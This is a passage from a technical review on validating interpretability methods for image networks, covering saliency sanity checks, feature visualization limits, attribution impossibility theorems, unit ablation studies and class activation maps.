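They explain the resemblance with a very small network that applies one 3 × 3 filter with weights $w$ to the image, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest to get its output $f$. The derivative for the pixel at position $(i,j)$ is

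$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{m=-1}^{1}\sum_{n=-1}^{1} a_{i+m,\,j+n}\,w_{mn},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area such as a wall, the filter gives the same result at all nine neighbouring positions, so every pixel there gets the same derivative. Where the wall meets a lampshade, some of the results are positive and others negative, and the derivative differs from its surroundings. This happens with random weights as well as learned ones. Leavitt and Morcos add that edges also attract human attention, so a map that emphasizes them will seem reasonable to people even if it contains no information about the network.

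The result also matters for the projections that Zeiler and Fergus used to show what activates a unit, because guided backpropagation builds on their method. A theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, found that both methods partly reconstruct the input image under certain conditions. The fragments of dog faces and keyboards in the 2013 paper may therefore look sharp partly because the method reconstructs the original photographs.

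The highlighted region of a unit can't fail the test in the same way, because it shows the unit's own output. Randomizing the layers above the unit leaves its activation map unchanged, as it should, because those layers aren't used to compute it. An untrained network is still a useful comparison for the unit's name, as it was for La Rosa and colleagues' default labels.

### When an unchanged heatmap is correct

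Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a heatmap may stay the same because the correct explanation has stayed the same. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so trained and untrained networks both respond to the digit, and an accurate heatmap would mark it in both cases. Photographs in ImageNet often show a single object in the centre, which could have a similar effect.

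In their terms, the task confounds the test because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to compare the heatmaps. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that an untrained one has no reason to prefer:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
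- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name the one from a fixed group of five classes. Its accuracy was about 77%.

In all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and untrained networks. In the pairs of pictures, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the maps for an untrained ResNet18 and for one without the extra training marked both halves. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason to prefer either method based on this test. They also worry that the test is too easy to pass.

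Yona and Greenfeld's experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. They don't make its maps of ordinary photographs more informative, because the maps for trained and random networks still look alike on those images. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly argues that failing such a test shows that some combination of method and task produces plausible maps even with random weights, not that the method ignores the weights in general. Yona and Greenfeld demonstrate the differences with example maps, so their evidence also relies on visual inspection.

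*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), by another group, repeats the original experiments and reports that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights. These methods do not include guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradients.

### Why noise gets the best score

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that the randomization test ranks heatmap methods differently from a test that blurs parts of the image. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers replaced the 30 regions that a heatmap marked as most important with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how much the prediction suffered. Guided backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients,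 but worse than all three on the randomization test.

Some of the disagreement comes from the measure of similarity. For a patch at the same position in two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, SSIM is

$$\frac{c+2\,m_A m_B}{c+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{d+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{d+v_A+v_B},$$

where $m$ is the mean of a patch, $v$ its variance, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ the covariance of the two patches, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. If the heatmaps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and the score is close to its minimum. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in ReLU networks do resemble noise, so this probably helps the plain gradient to pass.

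Randomizing the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and an accurate heatmap will leave the lake dark before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16 when they randomized everything above the twelfth layer. ResNets have connections that skip a layer and pass its input on unchanged. When the researchers randomized one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

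Even in a network without such connections, strong activations tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues prove this for a single unit with random weights. Suppose that it receives input from two equally large groups of activations, and that every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group contributes more is at most

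$$\frac12-\frac{\arctan 10}{\pi}\approx 3\%.$$

An accurate heatmap will therefore often keep its bright areas after randomization, and a method that changes completely may just be adding noise.

Binder and colleagues agree that a heatmap should respond to changes in the network. They think researchers should use the test only to check whether the weights affect the heatmap at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They acknowledge that their own test is also imperfect, because partly blurred photographs are unlike anything the network saw in training, and altering the photographs in other ways would give different scores.

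### Repairs and recent uses

Several papers propose fixes to the test or the heatmaps. Sundararajan and Taly replied early on that Integrated Gradients passes if you keep the signs, and Binder and colleagues agree that the signs matter. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two new versions of the test, one that uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise and another that avoids the biased similarity measures.

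*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) instead modified gradient × input and a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, so that the outline of a bird largely disappeared when VGG-16 had random weights. Losing the outline is not necessarily an improvement, because later work by Binder and colleagues suggests that some of it may belong in the map even when the weights are random.

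Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both kinds of randomization to networks that locate objects in images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized a new image classifier called HiT and found low similarity between the heatmaps before and after. The paper takes this as a sign that the model really uses the highlighted regions. The low similarity shows that the weights affect the heatmaps, but not that the heatmaps mark the right regions.

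### Comparing synthetic and natural images layer by layer

A feature visualization starts from noise, so it can't fail by copying a photograph's outlines, but it may activate a unit in a way that no photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in GoogLeNet (which they call Inception-V1). They chose the units that give the class scores, so they knew what each unit should respond to, and made the images with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

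If the synthetic image for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images. They did this for two photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), two photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and a synthetic image paired with a photograph of its class ($s_{\text{vis}}$). They then rescaled the result so that 0 means no more similar than different classes and 1 means as similar as two photographs of one class:

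$$r = \frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}$$

For example, if the three correlations in a layer were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32 (invented figures), $r$ would be 0.1.

$r$ was close to zero through about the first two thirds of the network. In these layers, the activations for a synthetic cat differed from those for photographs of cats about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third, and other measures of correlation gave the same result.

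Even a perfect visualization should produce somewhat different activations from natural photographs. Photographs of cats also share sofas and carpets, which a visualization should leave out. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthetic image may also differ in the earliest layers, which respond to colours and edges. These reasons are less convincing for the middle layers, which are supposed to contain units for textures and parts of objects. In those layers, a picture of paws and whiskers ought to produce activations closer to those for a cat than to those for a pizza.

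Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. This is well supported for the class units they tested, but they did not test hidden units such as the fur or curve detectors, which are fewer layers from the pixels. Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images helped their participants with hidden units of the same network, so these images contain usable information. An image may reveal what a unit responds to even if it activates the unit through an unusual path in the network.

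### Newer synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run their check. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a related measure for MACO, the image synthesis method introduced in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*. This measure, a plausibility score, compares the network's intermediate-layer representations of a synthetic image with those of ImageNet photographs of the same class. MACO did better than the older method from *Feature Visualization* on this score and two others, for two vision transformers and a ResNet. This is encouraging, but beating the older method is a lower standard than approaching the similarity between two photographs of the same class.

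*Sparks of Explainability* also points out that methods with a learned prior will inevitably do well on such a score, because the prior forces their images to resemble natural ones. A good score could then come mostly from the second network that supplies the prior rather than the network under study.

*VITAL* (2025) presents another method and compares it with MACO, among others, by how recognizable and natural the images are. In one test, a model that was not trained on the ImageNet labels identified the correct class for 69% of real photographs but only 13% of MACO's images from a ResNet-50. *VITAL* reports cleaner images than its competitors for several networks, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, though all the methods do poorly on complex spatial arrangements. Recognizable images are easier to interpret, but a recognizable image of a candle could still activate the middle layers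 quite differently from a photograph of one.

### What the largest and smallest values determine

Geirhos and colleagues also examined whether a better method could make feature visualization reliable in general. An ideal method would find the exact inputs that activate a unit most and least. They prove that even with both inputs and their activations, one can't predict how the unit will respond to other inputs without already knowing a great deal about it.

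Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 30. Someone who guesses 15 for every photograph will never be wrong by more than 15. According to the theorem, no rule for interpreting the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any such rule, there is a unit with the same two pictures and extreme values for which the rule is wrong by at least 15 on some input.

This happens even with very simple functions. Take an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and a unit that computes

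$$f(x) = a x_1 + (1-a)x_2$$

for some $a$ between 0 and 1. The activation is highest, at 1, when both pixels are 1, and lowest, at 0, when both are 0. The two pictures are therefore identical for $a = 0.9$ and $a = 0.1$. But if only the first pixel is 1, the activation is 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

The table shows what someone could predict about a new input from the two extremes, depending on what they already know about the unit:

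| What is known about the unit's function | Exact activation | Activation within a small error | Whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize error on its data | No | No | No |
| It changes at a rate of at most $L$ | No | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
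| It is monotonic (never reverses direction) | No | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With one input, two points determine a straight line, and a constant function has the same value everywhere. Neither case applies to a unit that detects lamps, because its input has thousands of pixels and its activation varies. The remaining exception is a low limit on how fast the activation can change. This limit keeps the activation high near the maximum and low near the minimum, but it has to be known in advance.

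### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem shows that no fixed rule for the viewer is guaranteed to work, because for any such rule there is a unit that defeats it. The proof gives no reason to think that training often produces such units. The row for trained networks means only that some network of this kind would mislead the viewer.

Units in real networks are much more regular than the theorem requires. The activation of a curve unit, for example, falls smoothly as a curve turns away from the preferred orientation, so a picture of the preferred curve helps predict the response to other curves. In the human experiments, synthetic images helped people with photographs at the extremes of a unit's range but hardly at all with less extreme ones. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies that the extremes may be a poor guide to the values in between, where most photographs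 lie.

People who also look at natural photographs have more information than the theorem assumes. Each photograph and its activation give one more known value of the function, and photographs from the whole range of activations include the values between the extremes. In Huszár's example of a unit that responds to static, the photographs would immediately correct the impression made by the grey square. But a few dozen known values still don't determine a function of thousands of pixels. To predict a new response, the viewer has to assume that images that look alike to people also activate the unit alike. This is often true in trained networks, but not always. The curve units, for example, reacted strongly to barely visible changes. Viewers can test the assumption for a given unit by predicting its response to new photographs.

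Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its feature visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. They advise researchers to use these visualizations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other methods, such as examining photographs from the dataset.

### Attributions that cannot answer the question

For some heatmap methods, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a comparable result. They consider methods that give each input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its contribution to the prediction. The theorem covers methods with two properties, which Integrated Gradients and the widely used method SHAP both have. A method is complete if the contributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction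 for a set of baseline inputs:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs, which may be the training data or a single black image. A method is linear if it treats features separately whenever the model does. If the prediction is a sum of functions of individual pixels, a linear method gives each pixel a contribution that depends only on that pixel's function.

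Completeness causes the problem. Imagine a network whose input is a single pixel. The baseline is a black pixel, which has a class score of 0.1. The actual pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and a class score of 0.7. Any complete method must assign the pixel a contribution of 0.6, the difference between the two scores, whether the score is rising, falling, or flat at a brightness of 0.5. A user who takes this contribution to mean that a brighter pixel would raise the score may therefore be wrong.

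Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to networks with many inputs. A user might try to tell from one feature's contribution which of two ways the model behaves near an image, such as whether the score rises or falls. In the worst case, the rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to no more than 1, the same total as flipping a coin. The proof requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood of interest and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently near the image than farther away, as neural networks can.

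To find out whether this matters for networks produced by training, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them collections of small images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images they were no better than guessing. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel. Changing one pixel rarely changes an image classifier's output much, so these results are weaker evidence about heatmaps that mark a whole object, such as a lamp.

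The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up to a difference in the class score, or a unit's highlighted region, which is not an attribution. It also doesn't rule out using the plain gradient for small enough changes to the image, since the gradient measures exactly how the score responds to them.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering questions about a network's behaviour by changing the input many times and recording the output. Suppose that the score changes by no more than the input does, and that we want to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can change the score by at least 1%. With $n$ random changes, their formula gives a probability of at least

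$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\times0.01}{1\times0.05}\right)^n$$

of detecting such an effect, or 92% for five changes. The cost rises exponentially with the number of pixels that one varies together, and for ten pixels they estimate about 20,000 evaluations. Researchers can avoid most of this cost by testing one specific change, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their grey square.

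## Interventions on units

Changing the image, for example by covering part of it with a grey square, shows how a network's output depends on the image, but not which units produce the effect. To find out whether a network uses its lamp unit, researchers have to switch that unit off or force it on, and compare the network's output before and after.

### Ablating units in a scene classifier

In 2020, Bau and colleagues ablated units of a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They first named the 512 units in its last convolutional layer with a revised version of the 2017 method. In this version, a segmentation model rather than human annotators outlines the concepts, so they could measure overlap on the scene network's own validation photographs instead of on Broden. The new list has 1,825 concepts but no textures or whole scenes. Most are halves of objects, such as the top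 half of a car, which a program cut out to detect units that respond to parts. The segmentation model has a mean IoU of only 23.4% for objects, so a unit's low score may be partly due to errors in the outlines.

With the old cutoff of 0.04, units in this layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 responds to airplanes (IoU 0.09), although "airplane" is not among the training labels. A simple threshold on this unit separates the two airplane classes in ImageNet from the other classes with a balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections) of 85.6%. Like the informedness of the Monarch unit, this figure is compatible with many false alarms. If the two rates are equal, only about one in 85 ImageNet photographs above the threshold shows an airplane.

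Bau and colleagues tested what the units do by setting the units' output to zero without retraining the network. They measured balanced accuracy for one class at a time, so chance is 50%. For each class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy on training photographs fell when each was removed alone, then tested the effect of removing larger groups on validation photographs. The four most important units for "ski resort" were those named snow, mountain, house and tree.

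| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

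Bau and colleagues picked the units by how much damage removing them caused, so some damage was inevitable. It is more surprising that 4% of the layer is nearly enough to recognise a class, and that removing these units hardly affects the other classes. Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection in this layer is not spurious. For ski resorts, the units' names fit the scene very well, but the names played no part in choosing the units, and readers have to judge the fit themselves. The study also relates names to importance across the whole layer. Units that were among the four most important for many classes tended to have a higher IoU than units that mattered to one class or none.

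The same units help explain how altered images can fool the network. Bau and colleagues changed a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that people can't see the difference, and the network classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, while units for beds, heads and sofas fired where the photograph shows none of these. Across 1,000 altered photographs, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the false one.

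### Switching objects on and off in generated images

A scene classifier outputs scores for scenes rather than for objects such as trees, so researchers can only infer the role of a tree unit from the scenes that the network gets wrong when that unit is turned off. Image generators allow a more direct test because trees appear in the output, and a program can count their pixels.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ran this test on generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *GAN Dissection*. A GAN's generator turns random numbers into an image, and learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. The units in its convolutional layers have activation maps, but the generator computes these before the image exists, so a unit that is active where a tree will appear may help produce the tree but can't be detecting it.

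For a set of units $U$ and a concept $c$, they define the average causal effect as

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}\,[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}\,[s_c(x_{\text{off}})].$$

Here $x_{\text{on}}$ is the image with the units forced to a high value, $x_{\text{off}}$ is the image with the units at zero, and $s_c$ is 1 for pixels that a segmentation model labels as $c$ and 0 for others. The average is over many images and positions. Since objects tend to depend on several units, the researchers used optimization to search for the set of units with the largest effect.

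The 2020 study chose its tree units by IoU instead. This makes it a better test of the names, because the units were named before their effect was measured, and the effect could have failed to appear. In a GAN that generates pictures of churches, ablating the 20 units that best matched "tree" removed 53.3% of the tree pixels, measured over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and where a tree disappeared, the generator filled in the walls and windows behind it. So these units help to draw trees, although almost half of the tree pixels remained without them.

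Forcing units on gave more varied results. Setting 20 door units to a high value made the generator add a door whose size and style suited the building, most easily where there was already a window. It hardly ever added one to a tree or the sky. Later layers seem to override the door units where a door would be out of place, so these units draw doors only in certain surroundings.

Ablation has similar limits in other scenes. *GAN Dissection* reports that switching off 20 units removed most people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms. The researchers suspect that the generator has learned that some objects are optional and others are essential to a scene.

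In one of these experiments, the researchers looked at the top ten images for each unit in one layer and in about ten minutes picked out 20 units whose images contained obvious flaws. Ablating these units improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% for the random ablations. Inspecting ten images per unit was enough to form a useful hypothesis here, and the intervention with its random control confirmed it.

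The generator test can also fail to produce the concept. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies features that a sparse autoencoder found in a diffusion model. One feature's synthesized image clearly shows diagonal strokes, but forcing the feature on produced ordinary images with no consistent diagonal structure. The paper points out that forcing a feature on reveals its effects on later computation, which may differ from what activates it. A name that correctly describes what activates a feature can therefore describe its effects poorly.

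### Selective units and overall accuracy

Two years before the ski resort experiment, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had questioned whether units with an obvious meaning matter at all. They measured how selective a unit is for one class:

$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

In this formula, $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that fires on a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all of them.

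Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing it (0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. The researchers warn that studying highly selective units, or the images that activate them most, may be misleading.

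Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy does not show the damage to individual classes. They ablated units of AlexNet and ResNet18 and measured accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

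These results are compatible because the overall drop is the average of the drops $\Delta_k$ in the $K$ classes, provided that each class has the same number of test images:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

With 365 classes, the 23-point drop for "youth hostel" adds only 0.06 points to the overall drop. Even removing a unit that made one average class unrecognisable would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.14 points, while removing one that lowered accuracy on every class by half a point would lower it by 0.5. A specialised unit therefore almost inevitably looks unimportant when judged by overall accuracy across many classes. Zhou and colleagues confirm that removing more selective units lowers overall accuracy less, but find that it lowers accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

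This arithmetic explains the CIFAR-10 result less well, because losing one of ten classes would lower overall accuracy noticeably. But most of the negative correlation there came from early layers, which tend to respond to edges and colours needed to recognise every class.

Picking the largest of 365 drops also exaggerates the effect of any ablation, since some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by randomly rotating the layer, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and ablating the resulting mixtures of units. Ablating single units caused larger drops in individual classes than ablating these mixtures did. They also found that removing the five units that mattered most to a class caused an average drop of about 28 points in that class, while removing random units made almost no difference.

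Their most useful result for judging unit names comes from a prediction test. They trained a simple classifier on three AlexNets to predict which class would be harmed most by removing a unit, using only the unit's IoU with each labelled concept. On two further AlexNets, the classifier picked the right class out of 365 for 39% of units. A unit's overlap with concepts therefore gives some information about how the network uses it, although the prediction was wrong for most units.

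Other studies are consistent with these findings. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) concluded that interpretable units are not critical to generalization, but they used "interpretable" to mean highly selective for one class.

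A lamp unit does not have to be selective in this sense. A unit that responds perfectly to something four out of ten classes share equally has an index of only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, and that the results might not hold for other features.

### Training networks with less selective units

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that it had during training. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place, because another network might solve the task differently. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the training. They added the average selectivity index to the quantity that training minimizes:

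$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$$

The classification error is the usual cross-entropy. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units, and a positive one rewards them. The index covers all convolutional layers but not the output layer, which has to be selective to predict a class.

For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the moderate penalty $\alpha=-1$ reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was about the same as without a penalty when selectivity was 0.12, and fell below that level only when selectivity was under about 0.10. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, and the strongest reward lowered the ResNet18's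 accuracy to about 25%.

Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the weighted mixture of units with the highest selectivity, because a network might avoid the penalty by spreading a selective response over several units. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not moved all their selectivity into mixtures. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where Bau and colleagues found the most object units in VGG-16. The result is therefore weakest in the layers that matter most for the names they gave to units.

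These experiments show that a network can classify well without strongly class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. For example, the bed unit in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet matters for classifying "bedroom", even if a differently trained AlexNet could manage without it. Leavitt and Morcos later suggested that class selectivity in single neurons may be a distraction from understanding how networks function. That is fair for class selectivity, but it goes too far if applied to selectivity for concepts such as lamps. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data, so it may have helped a network learn even if the finished network could do without it.

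### How interventions can mislead

An ablation may have no effect because other units serve the same function. If either of two lamp units is enough to recognise a bedroom, removing only one has no effect, and a researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that the network ignores lamps. Generators have many overlapping units, such as the 65 of 512 that match sofas in one layer of a living room GAN. In the kitchen GAN of the 2020 study, the generator sometimes draws a window while the unit for windows is inactive.

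Removing several units together helps, but the researcher has to find them all. The researcher can also remove a direction, which takes the pattern out of every unit that carries part of it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating one unit that distinguishes function words from content words in a language model barely changed the predictions. But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

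The opposite error occurs when an intervention creates activations that never arise naturally. The damage may then come from unusual input to later layers rather than the loss of the concept. The choice of neutral value also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because a unit with a ReLU often outputs zero anyway, while no real photograph may produce a constant average map.

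Forcing units or features to high values is riskier. *Concept Steerers* (2025), a study of a diffusion model, reports that strong changes sometimes alter other things in the image, such as the style of a bench. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) makes such effects visible by reconstructing an image from the altered activations of a vision model. Pushing the activations straight along a gradient made the image collapse at a low strength. Changing only selected sparse features gave a stronger response and affected other features less.

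An intervention can also go wrong for technical reasons. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which the researchers changed a feature in the wrong direction. The output ReLU cut off the result, so they measured an effect of exactly zero even though the feature does affect the output.

Even a clear ablation effect does not settle which word best describes a unit. Ablating snow units harms recognition of ski resorts, but we would expect the same if the units responded to any large white surface. To tell these descriptions apart, we would have to check scenes with white walls and no snow. Zhou and colleagues describe an AlexNet unit as responding to trade signs on a white background. Removing it mainly harmed recognition of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle", which supports their description better than a drop in any one of these classes would.

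In generators, the segmentation model's vocabulary limits the choice of labels. *GAN Dissection* compares its labels with human ones for 154 units of a living room GAN. The labels matched for 104 units, and most of the others were close, such as "curtain" where people said "window". If an ablation removes a window along with its curtains, counting pixels can't show which word is better. For another unit, people who saw the top 20 images wrote "sofa", while the program's label, based on 1,000 images, was "ceiling". Intervening on this unit could help by showing whether the sofa or the ceiling changes.

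### Learned features in newer networks

Much of the intervention work of 2025 and 2026 concerns features from sparse autoencoders, often in vision transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares suppressing a feature to knocking out a gene, and argues that nobody had systematically studied vision models by going from observation to hypothesis to experiment, which is a little unfair to the ablation studies above. The newer methods can need extra controls. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a ConvNeXt, sets a feature to zero and then replaces the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This reconstruction is inexact and could change the prediction by itself, so the study compares each ablation with an unaltered reconstruction and with the removal of a random feature.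 It also removes the feature either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions of the map, to separate a local effect from a general one.

Some learned features have very specific effects. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found a "dragon" feature that, at full strength, moved most of the model's probability to the word "dragon". Other features had no clear effect. The paper gives three possible reasons: the feature may not influence the output, it may work only together with others, or the list of words may lack the right one.

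Strong activation for a class is also an unreliable sign that a network uses a feature to predict that class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) ablated features of a vision transformer, ViT-B, and found that in late layers the features that fired most prominently for a class worked against predicting it. Choosing features by their contribution to the output, rather than by activation, made the ablations more specific to the class.

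*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reconstructs an image from each convolutional unit and ranks the units by how much of that image's energy falls on a chosen region, here the tail of a Birman cat. Removing 70% of the units, starting with those most concentrated on the tail, left a class probability of 0.61, compared with 0.83 after random removal and 0.88 when the least concentrated units were removed first. The ranking from this one photograph also worked for other photographs of the class. Concentration on the region therefore helps predict which units matter, but it doesn't show that those units detect tails.

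*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tests whether the region highlighted for a transformer feature contains the cause of the feature's activation. The researchers added patches of the original photograph to a blank image and recorded how quickly the feature became active again. Choosing the patches where the feature fires most strongly worked much less well than choosing them with an attribution method that estimates each patch's influence. A transformer can pass information between distant patches, so a feature may fire on one part of a photograph because of another. In a convolutional network, the cause must lie within the unit's receptive field, but in deep layers that field can cover most of the photograph.

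## How other interpretation methods validate their highlighted regions

Besides regions where a single ordinary unit activates, researchers often highlight the area that raised a class score, the place where a specially trained filter activates, the patch most similar to a stored example, or the positions where a weighted combination of units is high. They support these highlights with quite different kinds of evidence.

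### Class heatmaps and the position of the object

CAM, short for class activation mapping, is the predecessor of Grad-CAM. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes it for networks that reduce each activation map in the last convolutional layer to its average and compute the class scores from these averages. If $w_k^c$ is the weight of unit $k$ for class $c$, the class score is

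$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij} = \frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the heatmap's value at position $(i,j)$, so the heatmap divides the class score exactly among the positions of the last layer. In such a network, Grad-CAM gives the same map apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. Grad-CAM also works for other networks.

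Researchers usually check these heatmaps against the position of the object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced a simple test called the pointing game. They compute the heatmap for a category that is present in a photograph and take its highest point. The point is a hit if it lies on an object of that category, with a tolerance of 15 pixels, and a miss otherwise. These are the percentages of hits for GoogLeNet, averaged over categories, on two collections of labelled photographs:

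| What chooses the point | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Zeiler and Fergus's projection | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

In the difficult photographs, the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. CAM's 80.8% is less impressive when compared with the first row, because always pointing at the centre of the photograph scores 69.5% without using a network. In a smaller network, one established heatmap method scored 68.1%, slightly below the centre baseline.

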